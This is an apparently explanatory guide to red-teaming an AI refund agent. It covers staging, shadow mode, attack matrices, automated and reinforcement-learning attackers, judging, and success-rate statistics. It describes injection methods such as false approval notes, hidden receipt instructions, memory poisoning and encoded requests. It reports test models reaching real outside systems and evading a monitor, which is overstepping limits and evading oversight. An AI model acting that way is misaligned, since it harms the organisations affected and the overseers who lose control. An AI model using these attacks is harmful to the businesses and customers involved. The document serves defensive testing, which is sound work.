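Containment can cause a false pass. Suppose the production agent can open any web link, but staging blocks them all. An attack that tries to send a customer's address to an outside server then fails only because of that block. Testers should direct such requests to a fake server inside the test environment and count anything it receives as a leak.

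The staging agent needs its own credentials, with the same permissions as the production agent's but over different accounts. Its payment key should be able to refund any test order and no real one. Testers can check this by trying the staging key on the production payment service, which should reject it. If the key works there, one wrong address in a settings file could cause the agent to refund real money during a test.

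Before the scan, the testers and the owners of every system involved should agree in writing on the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Anthropic advises putting these limits in the prompt as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If a claim is false, as it was in the July cases, the model may treat a real website as part of the simulation.

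Clear written limits can make an agent much less likely to act against real systems. When Anthropic replayed a key moment from the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of runs. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero. These replays covered only one situation and one model, so a written limit is no substitute for a closed network.

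In a scan of a finished product, adding test limits to the refund agent's instructions would make them differ from those used in production and reveal the test. If another model generates the attacks, the limits belong in that model's instructions. Network and credential controls can contain the refund agent without changing anything it reads.

**Stop conditions.** Testers should decide before a scan what will end it. For the refund agent, this could be a connection to an unapproved address, any use of a production key, or a monitoring failure. Anthropic built a monitor for its own evaluations that blocks a suspicious tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

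A monitor may work better if it is not shown the model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the July case, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The agent also needs a working way to stop. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running. It tried to give up seven more times and ended up inside another organisation's system. Anthropic now tells testers to confirm that a task is possible before they run it, because a model that can't reach its target often looks for another way.

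### Shadow mode

According to Microsoft's documentation, red-team runs contain only hostile inputs. Shadow mode shows how the agent handles ordinary ones. The agent receives real inputs, but software records its actions instead of carrying them out. At the shop, staff would keep answering customers while the agent received a copy of each email. It could look up the real order, but its refunds and replies would go only to a log.

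Suppose the agent proposes 900 refunds over two weeks and the rule check rejects 45 of them. Staff then pay 30 of those 45 to new cards because the customers' original cards have expired. The staging data included no expired cards, so the scan never showed that the rule would block refunds to honest customers.

Shadow mode is much weaker as a test of security. Two weeks of email may contain few attacks or none, and an attacker who never sees the agent's replies can't adjust to them. Longer conversations also become unrealistic, because the customer is answering a member of staff, not the agent. If the agent would have started by asking for a photo of the cracked kettle, the log can't show what the customer would have sent.

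Even opening a link in an email can leak data, because it sends a request to whoever controls the website, and the URL could contain a customer's details. The software therefore has to withhold outside web requests as well as refunds and replies. The logs contain real customer data and need the same protection as the production database. Before launch, the developer should erase whatever the agent stored in memory, since a hostile email from the trial could have left instructions there.

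## How are the attacks chosen and generated?

Testers take the attacker from the threat model and list every place where the attacker's text can reach the agent. They also list the outcomes that must never happen, and cross the two lists to get a test matrix. They then need separate attacks for each cell.

### From threat model to test matrix

A small matrix for the refund agent might look like this:

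| Entry point | Refund above a limit | Payment to someone else | Another customer's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email text | Several small claims on one order | A claim that the original card has expired | A question about where a "gift" went |
| Attached receipt | An inflated price | A different cardholder's name | A hidden instruction to look up another order |
| Delivery note typed at checkout | A false note that staff approved a larger refund | A false note naming a new card | A hidden instruction to add another order's details to the reply |
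| Agent's memory | A false note, planted by an earlier email, that the limits don't apply | A planted "preferred" card | A planted note that two customers share an account |

A fuller matrix would add a column for losses that the rules permit, such as $40 for a kettle that arrived intact.

The agent's tools are a good source of columns, since every tool that can spend money, send a message or change a record suggests at least one outcome to forbid. Other companies' scans can suggest more. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (The Hacker News, 2026) lists scenarios from OpenAI's testing, including fraudulent payment instructions, theft of cloud credentials and switching off two-factor login. The shop needs the payment scenario but can skip the two-factor one, because the refund agent has no tool that changes login settings.

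*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "adaptive" for two different advantages: knowing how the defence works, and being able to retry and revise the attack after each result. A former employee might know every refund limit but get only one try, while a stranger might know nothing but send fifty emails. Testing with and without each advantage gives four kinds of attacker, which turns the table's 12 cells into 48. At 20 attacks per cell, the scan has 960 attacks.

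Testers also have to decide whether the attacker can respond to what the agent does. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) let the attacker plant text once, in one place, and don't let him intervene after the agent starts work. This restriction is realistic for a poisoned invoice or web page. It makes the test too easy for the refund agent, whose attacker can read a refusal and reply with a more convincing story.

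### What OWASP and MITRE ATLAS add

Public lists help testers notice rows and columns they have forgotten. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, has one for agentic applications, with broad categories such as tool misuse and memory poisoning. MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems, grouped by the attacker's goal. A tester who had thought only about emails might add memory after reading the OWASP list, then look through ATLAS for known ways to poison it.

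Neither list contains the shop's $500 limit or its gift card tool, and their categories are much broader than the cells in the shop's own matrix. "Tool misuse," for example, covers both a single $900 refund and six refunds of $95, so a scan that tries only the $900 refund can still report that it tested the category.

Severity ratings based on general categories have the same weakness. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a red-teaming agent that tags its findings with categories from both lists. It rates each finding by its category and by how completely the target complied. A $5 gift card and a $5,000 refund could therefore both count as critical tool misuse. Reviewers can change the rating, and they will have to if the shop cares how much money is lost.

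Public benchmarks also omit some important attacks. When CAISI tested agents on AgentDojo, it had to add attacks that tried to make the agent run a malicious program, steal data in bulk or send personalised phishing emails. The agent frequently carried out all three.

### How Microsoft's pipeline produces attacks

Filling hundreds of cells by hand would take weeks. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent automates most of the work:

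1. **Policy.** The service drafts a list of prohibited and high-risk actions. A person has to confirm it before the run and can edit it.
2. **Seed objectives.** From that policy and the descriptions of the agent's tools, the service generates adversarial requests. For general content risks, such as violence, Microsoft supplies a ready-made set.
3. **Transformations.** PyRIT changes the form of each seed, for example by encoding the text, reversing its characters or spreading the request over several turns.
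4. **Mock tool outputs.** For indirect injection, the service pairs an ordinary user request with an email or document that has a gap in it. It puts the attack in the gap and returns the document to the agent through a mock tool call.
5. **Evaluators.** Models check the agent's replies and the outputs of its tool calls against the policy. Microsoft warns that they can produce false positives and recommends reviewing the results before acting on them.

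For the refund agent, the person who edits the policy in the first step has the most important job. Microsoft gives financial transactions as an example of actions an agent must not take or must get approval for. If the shop kept a rule that broad, a legitimate $40 refund could count as a violation. The editor has to replace it with the shop's real rules, such as the ban on refunds to a card that didn't pay for the order.

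The transformations increase the number of attacks without filling any more cells. To explain their purpose, Microsoft gives the example of a model that refuses a direct question about looting a bank but answers when the characters are reversed. This is a reasonable test of the model's refusals, and it may also show whether an input filter can read disguised text. But when a request for a $900 refund is written in 20 encodings, the rule check receives the same call each time. Dheekonda and colleagues' toolkit has more than 45 attack methods and 450 transformations. Pairing each method with each transformation would give over 20,000 attacks on one goal and could still leave split refunds untested.

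### Fixed attacks, and how 11% became 81%

A static attack set is a fixed collection of attacks, written without reference to the system under test. It costs little to run, and testers can compare two versions of an agent on the same attacks. But model developers can train against published sets. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

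CAISI showed in January 2025 that a fixed set of attacks can badly understate an agent's vulnerability. It tested an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random sample of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had set aside.

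Setting tasks aside mattered because an attack tuned to one task might work nowhere else. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which the red teamers hadn't used to develop them. A real attacker may therefore not need to know much about the particular agent.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but newer defences show a similar gap. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) says two of them are notably robust to static attacks, then argues for testing them with attacks that a model has learned to write. Static attacks are still worth running first, since an agent that fails them doesn't need a more expensive test.

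### Attacks that change after each response

An adaptive attack uses the target's behaviour to improve the next attempt. Software can automate this with two extra models:

1. An attacker model receives the goal and writes a hostile email.
2. The agent on staging processes the email.
3. A judging model scores how close the agent came to the goal.
4. The attacker model reads what happened and rewrites the email.

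The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. He and colleagues used two versions of it. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) develops several lines of attack at once and drops those that score badly. A genetic search keeps a varied collection of attacks and produces eight new ones in each of 31 rounds. Each version allowed about 250 attempts per task.

The choice of search made a large difference. Against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, TAP succeeded on 20 of 40 AgentDojo tasks and the genetic search on 37. Testing with TAP alone would have missed almost half of the tasks on which the agent was vulnerable. These aren't typical failure rates, though. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* explains that the researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against another unprotected model.

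An adaptive attack isn't always stronger than a fixed one. On an undefended Llama-3.1-8B, a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting hijacked 30% of 420 tasks. TAP hijacked 7.5% of the 40 selected tasks, and the genetic search hijacked 17.5%. The two sets of tasks differ, and the attacker model had only 4 billion parameters. Still, a team that replaced its fixed attacks with one of these searches could have found fewer faults.

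The loop also needs useful feedback. If the rule check blocks every forbidden refund, and the only feedback is whether money moved, the result is the same for every attempt and doesn't show which ones came closer to succeeding. Zhu and Yang's method, TrajRed, lists the tool calls that a successful attack would need and measures how far the agent got through them. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, TrajRed had a success rate of 77.1%, versus 58.3% for the strongest automatic method they compared it with.

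For the refund agent, testers could give an attack some credit when the agent opens the order, more when it requests a forbidden refund, and full credit when the payment goes through. They would base the credit on staging logs that customers never see, so the scan may find an attack faster than a customer could. This is an advantage before release, as long as the testers report which attacks depended on the logs.

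### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

In the searches above, the attacker model stays the same, so each task starts more or less from scratch. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model, making it more likely to write the kinds of attack that have worked before.

He and colleagues describe the method behind two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. For each task, the attacker writes a group of attacks. An attack that works gets a reward of 1 and one that fails gets 0. The training software then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

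*advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation*

If two of eight attacks succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes attacks like the successes more likely and attacks like the failures less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the attacker learns nothing from that group, so it is hard to train an attacker against a target that resists every attack.

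Once trained, the attacker can be quick and effective on unfamiliar tasks. *PISmith* (2026) reports training an attacker on only 100 question-answering samples, then testing it on 12 unseen benchmarks against a model hardened against prompt injection. On average, a single attempt succeeded 87% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in essentially every case. The attacker also needed fewer queries to the target in total than the search methods did.

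OpenAI has used this approach on its own agents since at least December 2025, when *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a trained attacker for the company's browser agent. In an example reported by The Decoder, a hostile email contained an instruction to send the user's resignation to the CEO. When the user later asked for an out-of-office message, the agent came across the email during the task and sent the resignation instead. After a security update, the agent noticed the instruction and asked the user what to do.

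Its successor, GPT-Red, learns through self-play. OpenAI trains it alongside a varied group of defender models. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and a defender earns one when it resists and still completes its original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) say in *GPT-Red* that the training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, far beyond what an ordinary developer could afford.

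Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios outside its training set. That is close to CAISI's 81% against a model about a year older, although the two tests used different scenarios.

OpenAI also aimed GPT-Red at a live agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising in simulation, GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to list a new $100 item at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. The minimum price was $0.50, so both prices were within the limit, just as a false $40 claim would be within the refund agent's limits.

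OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, on GPT-Red's attacks. The model fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This shows that the training worked against a familiar attacker, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of a set of "stronger" injections still succeed.

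OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so the shop's testers can't run it on their own agent. They could train a smaller attacker with a published method, but that requires machine-learning skills and many runs. For most teams, using an off-the-shelf model to search for attacks is more realistic.

### When thousands of attacks are mostly rewordings

An attack that repeats an old trick gets the same reward as one that uses a new trick, and repeating is easier. OpenAI had noticed in earlier research that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work.

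He and colleagues tested whether repetition matters when developers use the attacks to harden an agent. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks with 7,132 successful attacks, and RL-Hammer broke 33% with 4,282. They retrained one copy of the model on each collection of attacks, then tried three attacks that neither copy had seen. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's collection in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy.

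The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. They also tested PIPETTE-Red, their own attacker, which gets an extra reward for new techniques. The figures are hijacked tasks out of 40, under the most successful of the three attacks:

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
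| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of correct behaviour | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct behaviour | 6 | 5 | 1 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but in two of those the defences differed by only one or two tasks. Even the gap of eight tasks could be partly luck in a test this small. It is safer to conclude only that collecting more successful attacks didn't reliably produce a better defence.

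PIPETTE-Red's results are more convincing, because it came out ahead in every row. It also collected the most attacks from Qwen3-4B, 8,299, so a large collection does no harm if it is varied. Its extra reward works like this:

*coverage reward = success × (1 − how fully known techniques explain the attack)*

A successful attack gets no bonus if known techniques explain it completely, and a bonus of 0.8 if they explain only a fifth of it. To calculate the bonus, one language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, software reduces the descriptions to a short list of recurring techniques, and another model rates how well that list explains each new attack.

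By this measure, RL-Hammer and PISmith found few new techniques after the early part of training. Both had features meant to encourage variety, but those features measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its variety measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Help Net Security notes that the researchers haven't checked their rating of techniques against human judgement, and that they don't claim narrow coverage is the only cause of the weaker defence.

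The study evaluated attacks as training material, so it doesn't directly show how well they would work in a release test. But the same repetition would make a scan look more thorough than it was. Testers can check for it by ignoring the names and amounts in each successful email and asking what made the agent comply. If 300 emails worked because they claimed that a manager had approved the refund, the scan has found only one weakness. Repetition in the failed attacks also limits the statistical claims that a clean scan can support.

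### People compared with automated attackers

GPT-Red succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 13% for human red teamers on the same scenarios. Dylan Hunn, who helped create GPT-Red, says in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) that it is "extremely persistent about drilling down into an attack that it has discovered." This persistence is an advantage, but it makes comparisons with people depend heavily on how many attempts each side gets.

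The largest comparison has this problem. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges, such as making a protected chatbot reveal a secret. They counted each person's work on each challenge as one case. People who used automation solved 69.5% of their cases, and people who worked entirely by hand solved 47.6%. Dheekonda and colleagues cite these figures as a reason to automate red teaming. Both papers come from Dreadnode, a company that offers automated red-teaming tools.

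Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged 8.0. Of all attempts, 1.97% succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, 8 attempts would produce at least one success about 15% of the time, and 472 almost always would. Real attempts aren't independent and the challenges varied greatly in difficulty, but the number of attempts alone could explain a large gap between the success rates of automated and manual sessions.

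The researchers' labelling made this worse. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual, then trained a classifier in which the number of requests was the strongest signal. Someone who gave up after three tries was therefore very likely to count as a manual tester who failed.

People also chose their own methods. Those who wrote scripts were probably more skilled or more determined than average, and might have done better by hand too. But people had more reason to write scripts for hard challenges, which would lower automation's success rate. The study can't separate these effects. A fair comparison would assign the method at random and give both groups the same time or number of attempts.

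Of the 347 cases counted as "automated", 187 were mixed, meaning they also included manual sessions. People solved 63.1% of the mixed cases and 76.9% of the purely automated ones. Some people may have turned to a script only after failing by hand, so this gap doesn't show that human involvement lowers the success rate.

Two of the study's examples illustrate what each method is good for. In one, a script made 614 attempts to get hidden data out of a database, and the last one worked because of a slight misspelling. Few people would have kept going that long. In the other, a person got a chatbot to reveal its secret in 12 attempts by turning the request into a riddle.

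For the refund agent, people are most useful for finding cells missing from the matrix. Once a person finds an attack that works, software can try it with other entry points, different amounts and a few hundred ways of asking.

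## How is an attack judged successful, and what does the success rate measure?

Testers have to choose a judge, which is the program, model or person that decides whether each attack succeeded. They also have to choose how to count attempts. Either choice can change the success rate by a factor of five, even if the agent stays the same.

### Three kinds of judge

A program can judge an attack by checking what the agent did. For the refund agent, it reads the payment records on staging after each attack and counts any new refund that breaks the shop's rules. The check costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer every time. It can also catch losses that the rules permit. Because the testers invented the customer, they know that the kettle arrived intact and can mark the order so that any refund on it counts as a successful attack.

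But a program detects only what its author thought to check for. One of CAISI's test attacks tells an agent to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and the sent email, and then send the user a ransom demand. A program that searches only the sent folder would miss the theft, so it should also read the log of tool calls. The author also has to decide how to score partial success. If an attack counts only when the agent completes every step, an agent that sends out the files but never writes the ransom demand is scored as having resisted.

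A language model can read the whole transcript and judge things that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether a reply gives away a customer's address by describing how to find the house, but its mistakes are harder to predict. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from tests of chatbots. Judges often marked one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Common judges also counted some made-up answers as successful attacks, and other research found that models favour their own output. The target models are old, so these examples are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it happens today.

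A model judge's error rate depends on the target, the attacks and the definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues say that studies rarely report how well the judge did on each target, so testers have to measure their own judge's error rate. They can have people label a few hundred transcripts without seeing the judge's decisions, then count the attacks that only the judge marked successful and those that only the people did.

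People judge attacks slowly, and they disagree when the definition of success is vague. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten prompts that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They found that answering would clearly have broken the policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. Before the scan, testers should write down what counts as success in terms that are easy to apply, such as "a refund to a card that didn't pay for the order" rather than "a suspicious refund."

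For the refund agent, a program should judge any outcome that appears in the payment records or tool calls. A model can screen the replies, and people can review whatever the model flags.

### How a small judging error distorts a low rate

A false positive is a failed attack that the judge counts as a success. When real successes are rare, even a few false positives can outnumber them. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula:

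*expected reported rate = share of real successes caught × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)*

Suppose testers run 10,000 attacks with a true success rate of 0.5%. The judge catches every real success, but it also flags 2% of the failures:

- Real successes: 0.5% of 10,000 = 50
- False positives: 2% of 9,950 = 199
- Reported rate: 249 ÷ 10,000 = 2.49%

The reported rate is five times the true one, and four out of five attacks flagged as successful actually failed. The error also makes improvement harder to see. If the developer fixes a fault and halves the true rate to 0.25%, the reported rate falls only to about 2.25%.

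Testers who know the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true success rate, but the estimate is unreliable when that rate is low. Suppose they measure the false-positive rate on 200 failed attacks that people have labelled. A judge with a 2% false-positive rate will mark about four of them as successes, but could easily mark two or six by chance. Two mistakes would give a corrected success rate of 1.5%, three times the true rate, and six would give a rate below zero.

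It is safer to have people review all 249 flagged transcripts. This removes the false positives but doesn't find successful attacks that the judge missed. At these rates, a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would probably miss them too. The payment records are the best way to find them, since they show every refund whether or not the judge flagged the transcript.

### Per attempt, per scenario and within k attempts

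A scenario is one attack goal in one setting, such as using a false delivery note to get an $80 refund paid to a new card. Testers try each scenario many times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose they try 20 scenarios 50 times each, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, ten in each of three scenarios.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | Successful attempts ÷ all attempts | 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3% |
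| Per scenario | Scenarios with at least one success ÷ all scenarios | 3 ÷ 20 = 15% |
| Within *k* attempts | Chance of at least one success in *k* attempts at a scenario, averaged over scenarios | 3% for *k* = 1, about 14% for *k* = 10, 15% for *k* = 50 |

A per-scenario rate means little unless the testers also report how many attempts they made at each scenario (*k*), since more attempts can only raise the rate. The threat model should determine *k*, which is 50 for a stranger who can send fifty emails and 1 for a poisoned invoice that the agent reads once.

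If every attempt has the same probability of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

*success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A 1% success rate is not very reassuring if the attacker can try 100 times without penalty.

Both assumptions often fail. In the example above, the formula predicts a 78% chance of success within 50 attempts, based on 3% per attempt, but the real figure was 15% because 17 of the scenarios never worked. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The most likely explanation for the gap is that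 the model resisted some attacks almost every time.

The formula can also give too low a result, because an attacker who reads each refusal and rewrites his email may be more likely to succeed on the tenth attempt than on the first.

The success rate also depends on which attacks are counted. In tests of its browser extension, Anthropic divides successes by the number of attacks the model encountered. Suppose the refund agent's testers hide instructions in 1,000 receipts, the agent opens only 400, and 20 attacks succeed. The success rate is 5% of the receipts the agent read, which better measures how easily the instructions mislead the model. An attacker's chance of success is better reflected by the rate across all receipts, which is 2%.

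### Why one average isn't enough

In its January 2025 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI used five malicious tasks and attempted each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over repeated attempts.

That is a large increase, but much smaller than the formula would predict. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of working, the chance of 25 straight failures would be less than one in a billion, and the average would have reached almost 100%. The success rate must therefore have varied greatly between tasks. For instance, the average would be 80% if four out of five tasks always succeeded eventually and the fifth never did. In CAISI's breakdown, some tasks did succeed far more often than 57% of the time and others far less.

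The tasks also differed in how much harm they would do. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger. Another, downloading and running a malicious program, succeeded often and could let an attacker take over the user's computer. The file theft with the ransom demand succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it for that reason, since one success would be far worse than many harmless emails.

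An average can even improve while the agent gets worse. Suppose the shop's testers try two attacks equally often, before and after an update:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate for a $5 gift card | 20% | 4% |
| Success rate for a $95 refund to a new card | 2% | 6% |
| Average success rate | 11% | 5% |
| Average loss per attempt | $1.45 | $2.95 |

The average success rate fell by more than half, but the average loss doubled. Testers calculate this loss by multiplying each success rate by the amount at stake and averaging the results. The method works well for money but badly for leaked addresses, which have no obvious price. Testers should report leaks separately and show the rate for each task next to any weighted total, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

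### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They treat a success rate as an estimate, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival among future patients. To know what it estimates, a reader has to know what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues, and the conditions of the attack, including how many attempts are allowed.

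They set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate comparable things. For example, doctors wouldn't judge a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate. The second, measurement validity, is that each test accurately measures what it is supposed to.

Their main example of the first problem is a published comparison of two methods for getting Llama 2 13B Chat to answer harmful requests. The newer method scored 89% and the older one 31%. But for each request, the newer method generated 392 responses under 49 different settings and used the most promising response. The older method searched for a good attack, then generated a single response. If each response had only a 1% chance of being harmful, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of the 392 was harmful. The newer method may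 still be better, but we can't tell from those two scores.

The researchers then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent 160 plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, with no attack method, and generated 50 responses to each at a setting that makes the output highly varied. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best specialised attack in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but its small size suggests that the attack's design made little difference.

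Judges can cause the second problem even when they are equally accurate on both systems. In the researchers' hypothetical example, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, it catches 76% of the real successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so it reports a success rate of 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%. Running more attacks would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the judge's errors.

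The paper deals with chatbots, but the same problems arise with agents. Suppose the shop's March scan sends one email per scenario and reports a 2% success rate, while the June scan sends 20 per scenario and reports that 12% of scenarios had at least one success. The testers can't tell from these two figures whether the agent became better or worse. They can compare June's rate per attempt with March's if they logged every attempt, but they would have to rerun the scan if they saved only one result per scenario.

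A developer comparing two versions of one agent can avoid most of these problems by keeping the scenarios, number of attempts and judge the same. With adaptive attacks, the emails will differ between versions, but the attacker model and its budget can stay fixed. The developer still needs to check the judge on both versions, because it may misclassify refusals that a new model phrases differently.

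None of this matters much when red teaming aims only to show that a failure is possible, a case that Chouldechova and colleagues exempt. One forbidden refund shows that the shop has a problem, whatever the success rate.

### Why legitimate tasks have to run alongside the attacks

Like the component tests, a scan needs legitimate requests, since an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%. Testers send these requests through the same agent, with the same controls switched on, and measure two more rates:

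*completion rate = legitimate tasks completed correctly ÷ legitimate tasks tried*

*wrongful-block rate = legitimate tasks refused or blocked ÷ legitimate tasks tried*

The two don't always add up to 100%, because an agent can also fail by making a mistake, such as refunding the wrong order. The program that reads the payment records can also judge these tasks.

The legitimate set should include honest emails that look like attacks. A customer might write, "Please ignore my last email and refund the toaster instead." An input filter that checks for attempts to override instructions could easily block this. The set should also include requests from customers with expired cards and from customers who return several items from one order.

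Small changes in the wrongful-block rate can matter more than large changes in the attack success rate, because most customers are honest. Suppose a new filter cuts the attack success rate from 3% to 1% but raises the wrongful-block rate from 1% to 5%. If the shop receives 10,000 honest requests and 20 hostile ones a month, the filter blocks 400 more honest requests and stops 0.4 more attacks on average each month. The filter might still be worthwhile if a single attack could empty the shop's account, but not if the typical loss is a $40 refund.

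Testers should also measure whether the agent completes the user's task during an attack. In each of CAISI's scenarios, the agent starts with a legitimate task and encounters the attack while working on it. An agent that notices the attack and abandons everything has avoided the hijacking, but attackers can use the same attack to stop it from working. An agent that obeys the attacker and also finishes the user's task may be more dangerous than one that fails visibly, because the user has less reason to check what else it did.

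Model developers face the same trade-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, the model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, but also refused malicious requests least often. Seeing only one of these results would give a very different impression of the model than seeing both.

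Wrongful refusals can fall as models improve. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests, compared with 3.05% for Haiku 4.5. The requests were questions about sensitive subjects, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a refund agent would turn away an honest customer.

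A fall in the total number of blocks is harder to interpret because the total includes correct blocks. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and said the safeguards were just as robust. Finding out how many honest users benefited requires judging the blocked requests individually.

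### What developers' own figures measure

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. The figures below come from Anthropic and from VentureBeat's reports on Anthropic's system cards. They show how much the success rate is affected by the counting method and by safeguards, the extra protections that Anthropic adds around the model.

| Model | Where the agent works | What the rate counts | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
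|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | Share of attacks encountered; attacker gets 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | At least one success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Share of attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The table's browser hijacking rates for Opus 4.8 and the older Opus 4.5 come from separate tests. The rate for Opus 4.8 is four times as high, but VentureBeat reports that within the newer test, rates fell with each generation of model. Stronger attacks are therefore a more plausible explanation for the difference than a weaker model.

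The success rate also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a graphical interface, while none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment.

Newer Claude models do much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 with one attempt. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios.

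Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in its system card. Help Net Security reports that the smaller Haiku 5.5, released in October, roughly matched Anthropic's largest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but did worse than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Most of these Haiku tests left out the production safeguards.

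OpenAI reports robustness, where a higher number is better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October 2026 scores for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, about 2.9% of the indirect attacks succeeded. That is close to the 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, but the comparison would be fair only if both tests used equally strong attacks, 15 attempts per scenario and the same safeguards. The kind of attack can also affect the score a great deal. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.5 measured only known attacks made through connectors, which link the model to outside services.

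## What can a clean scan establish, and what can it not?

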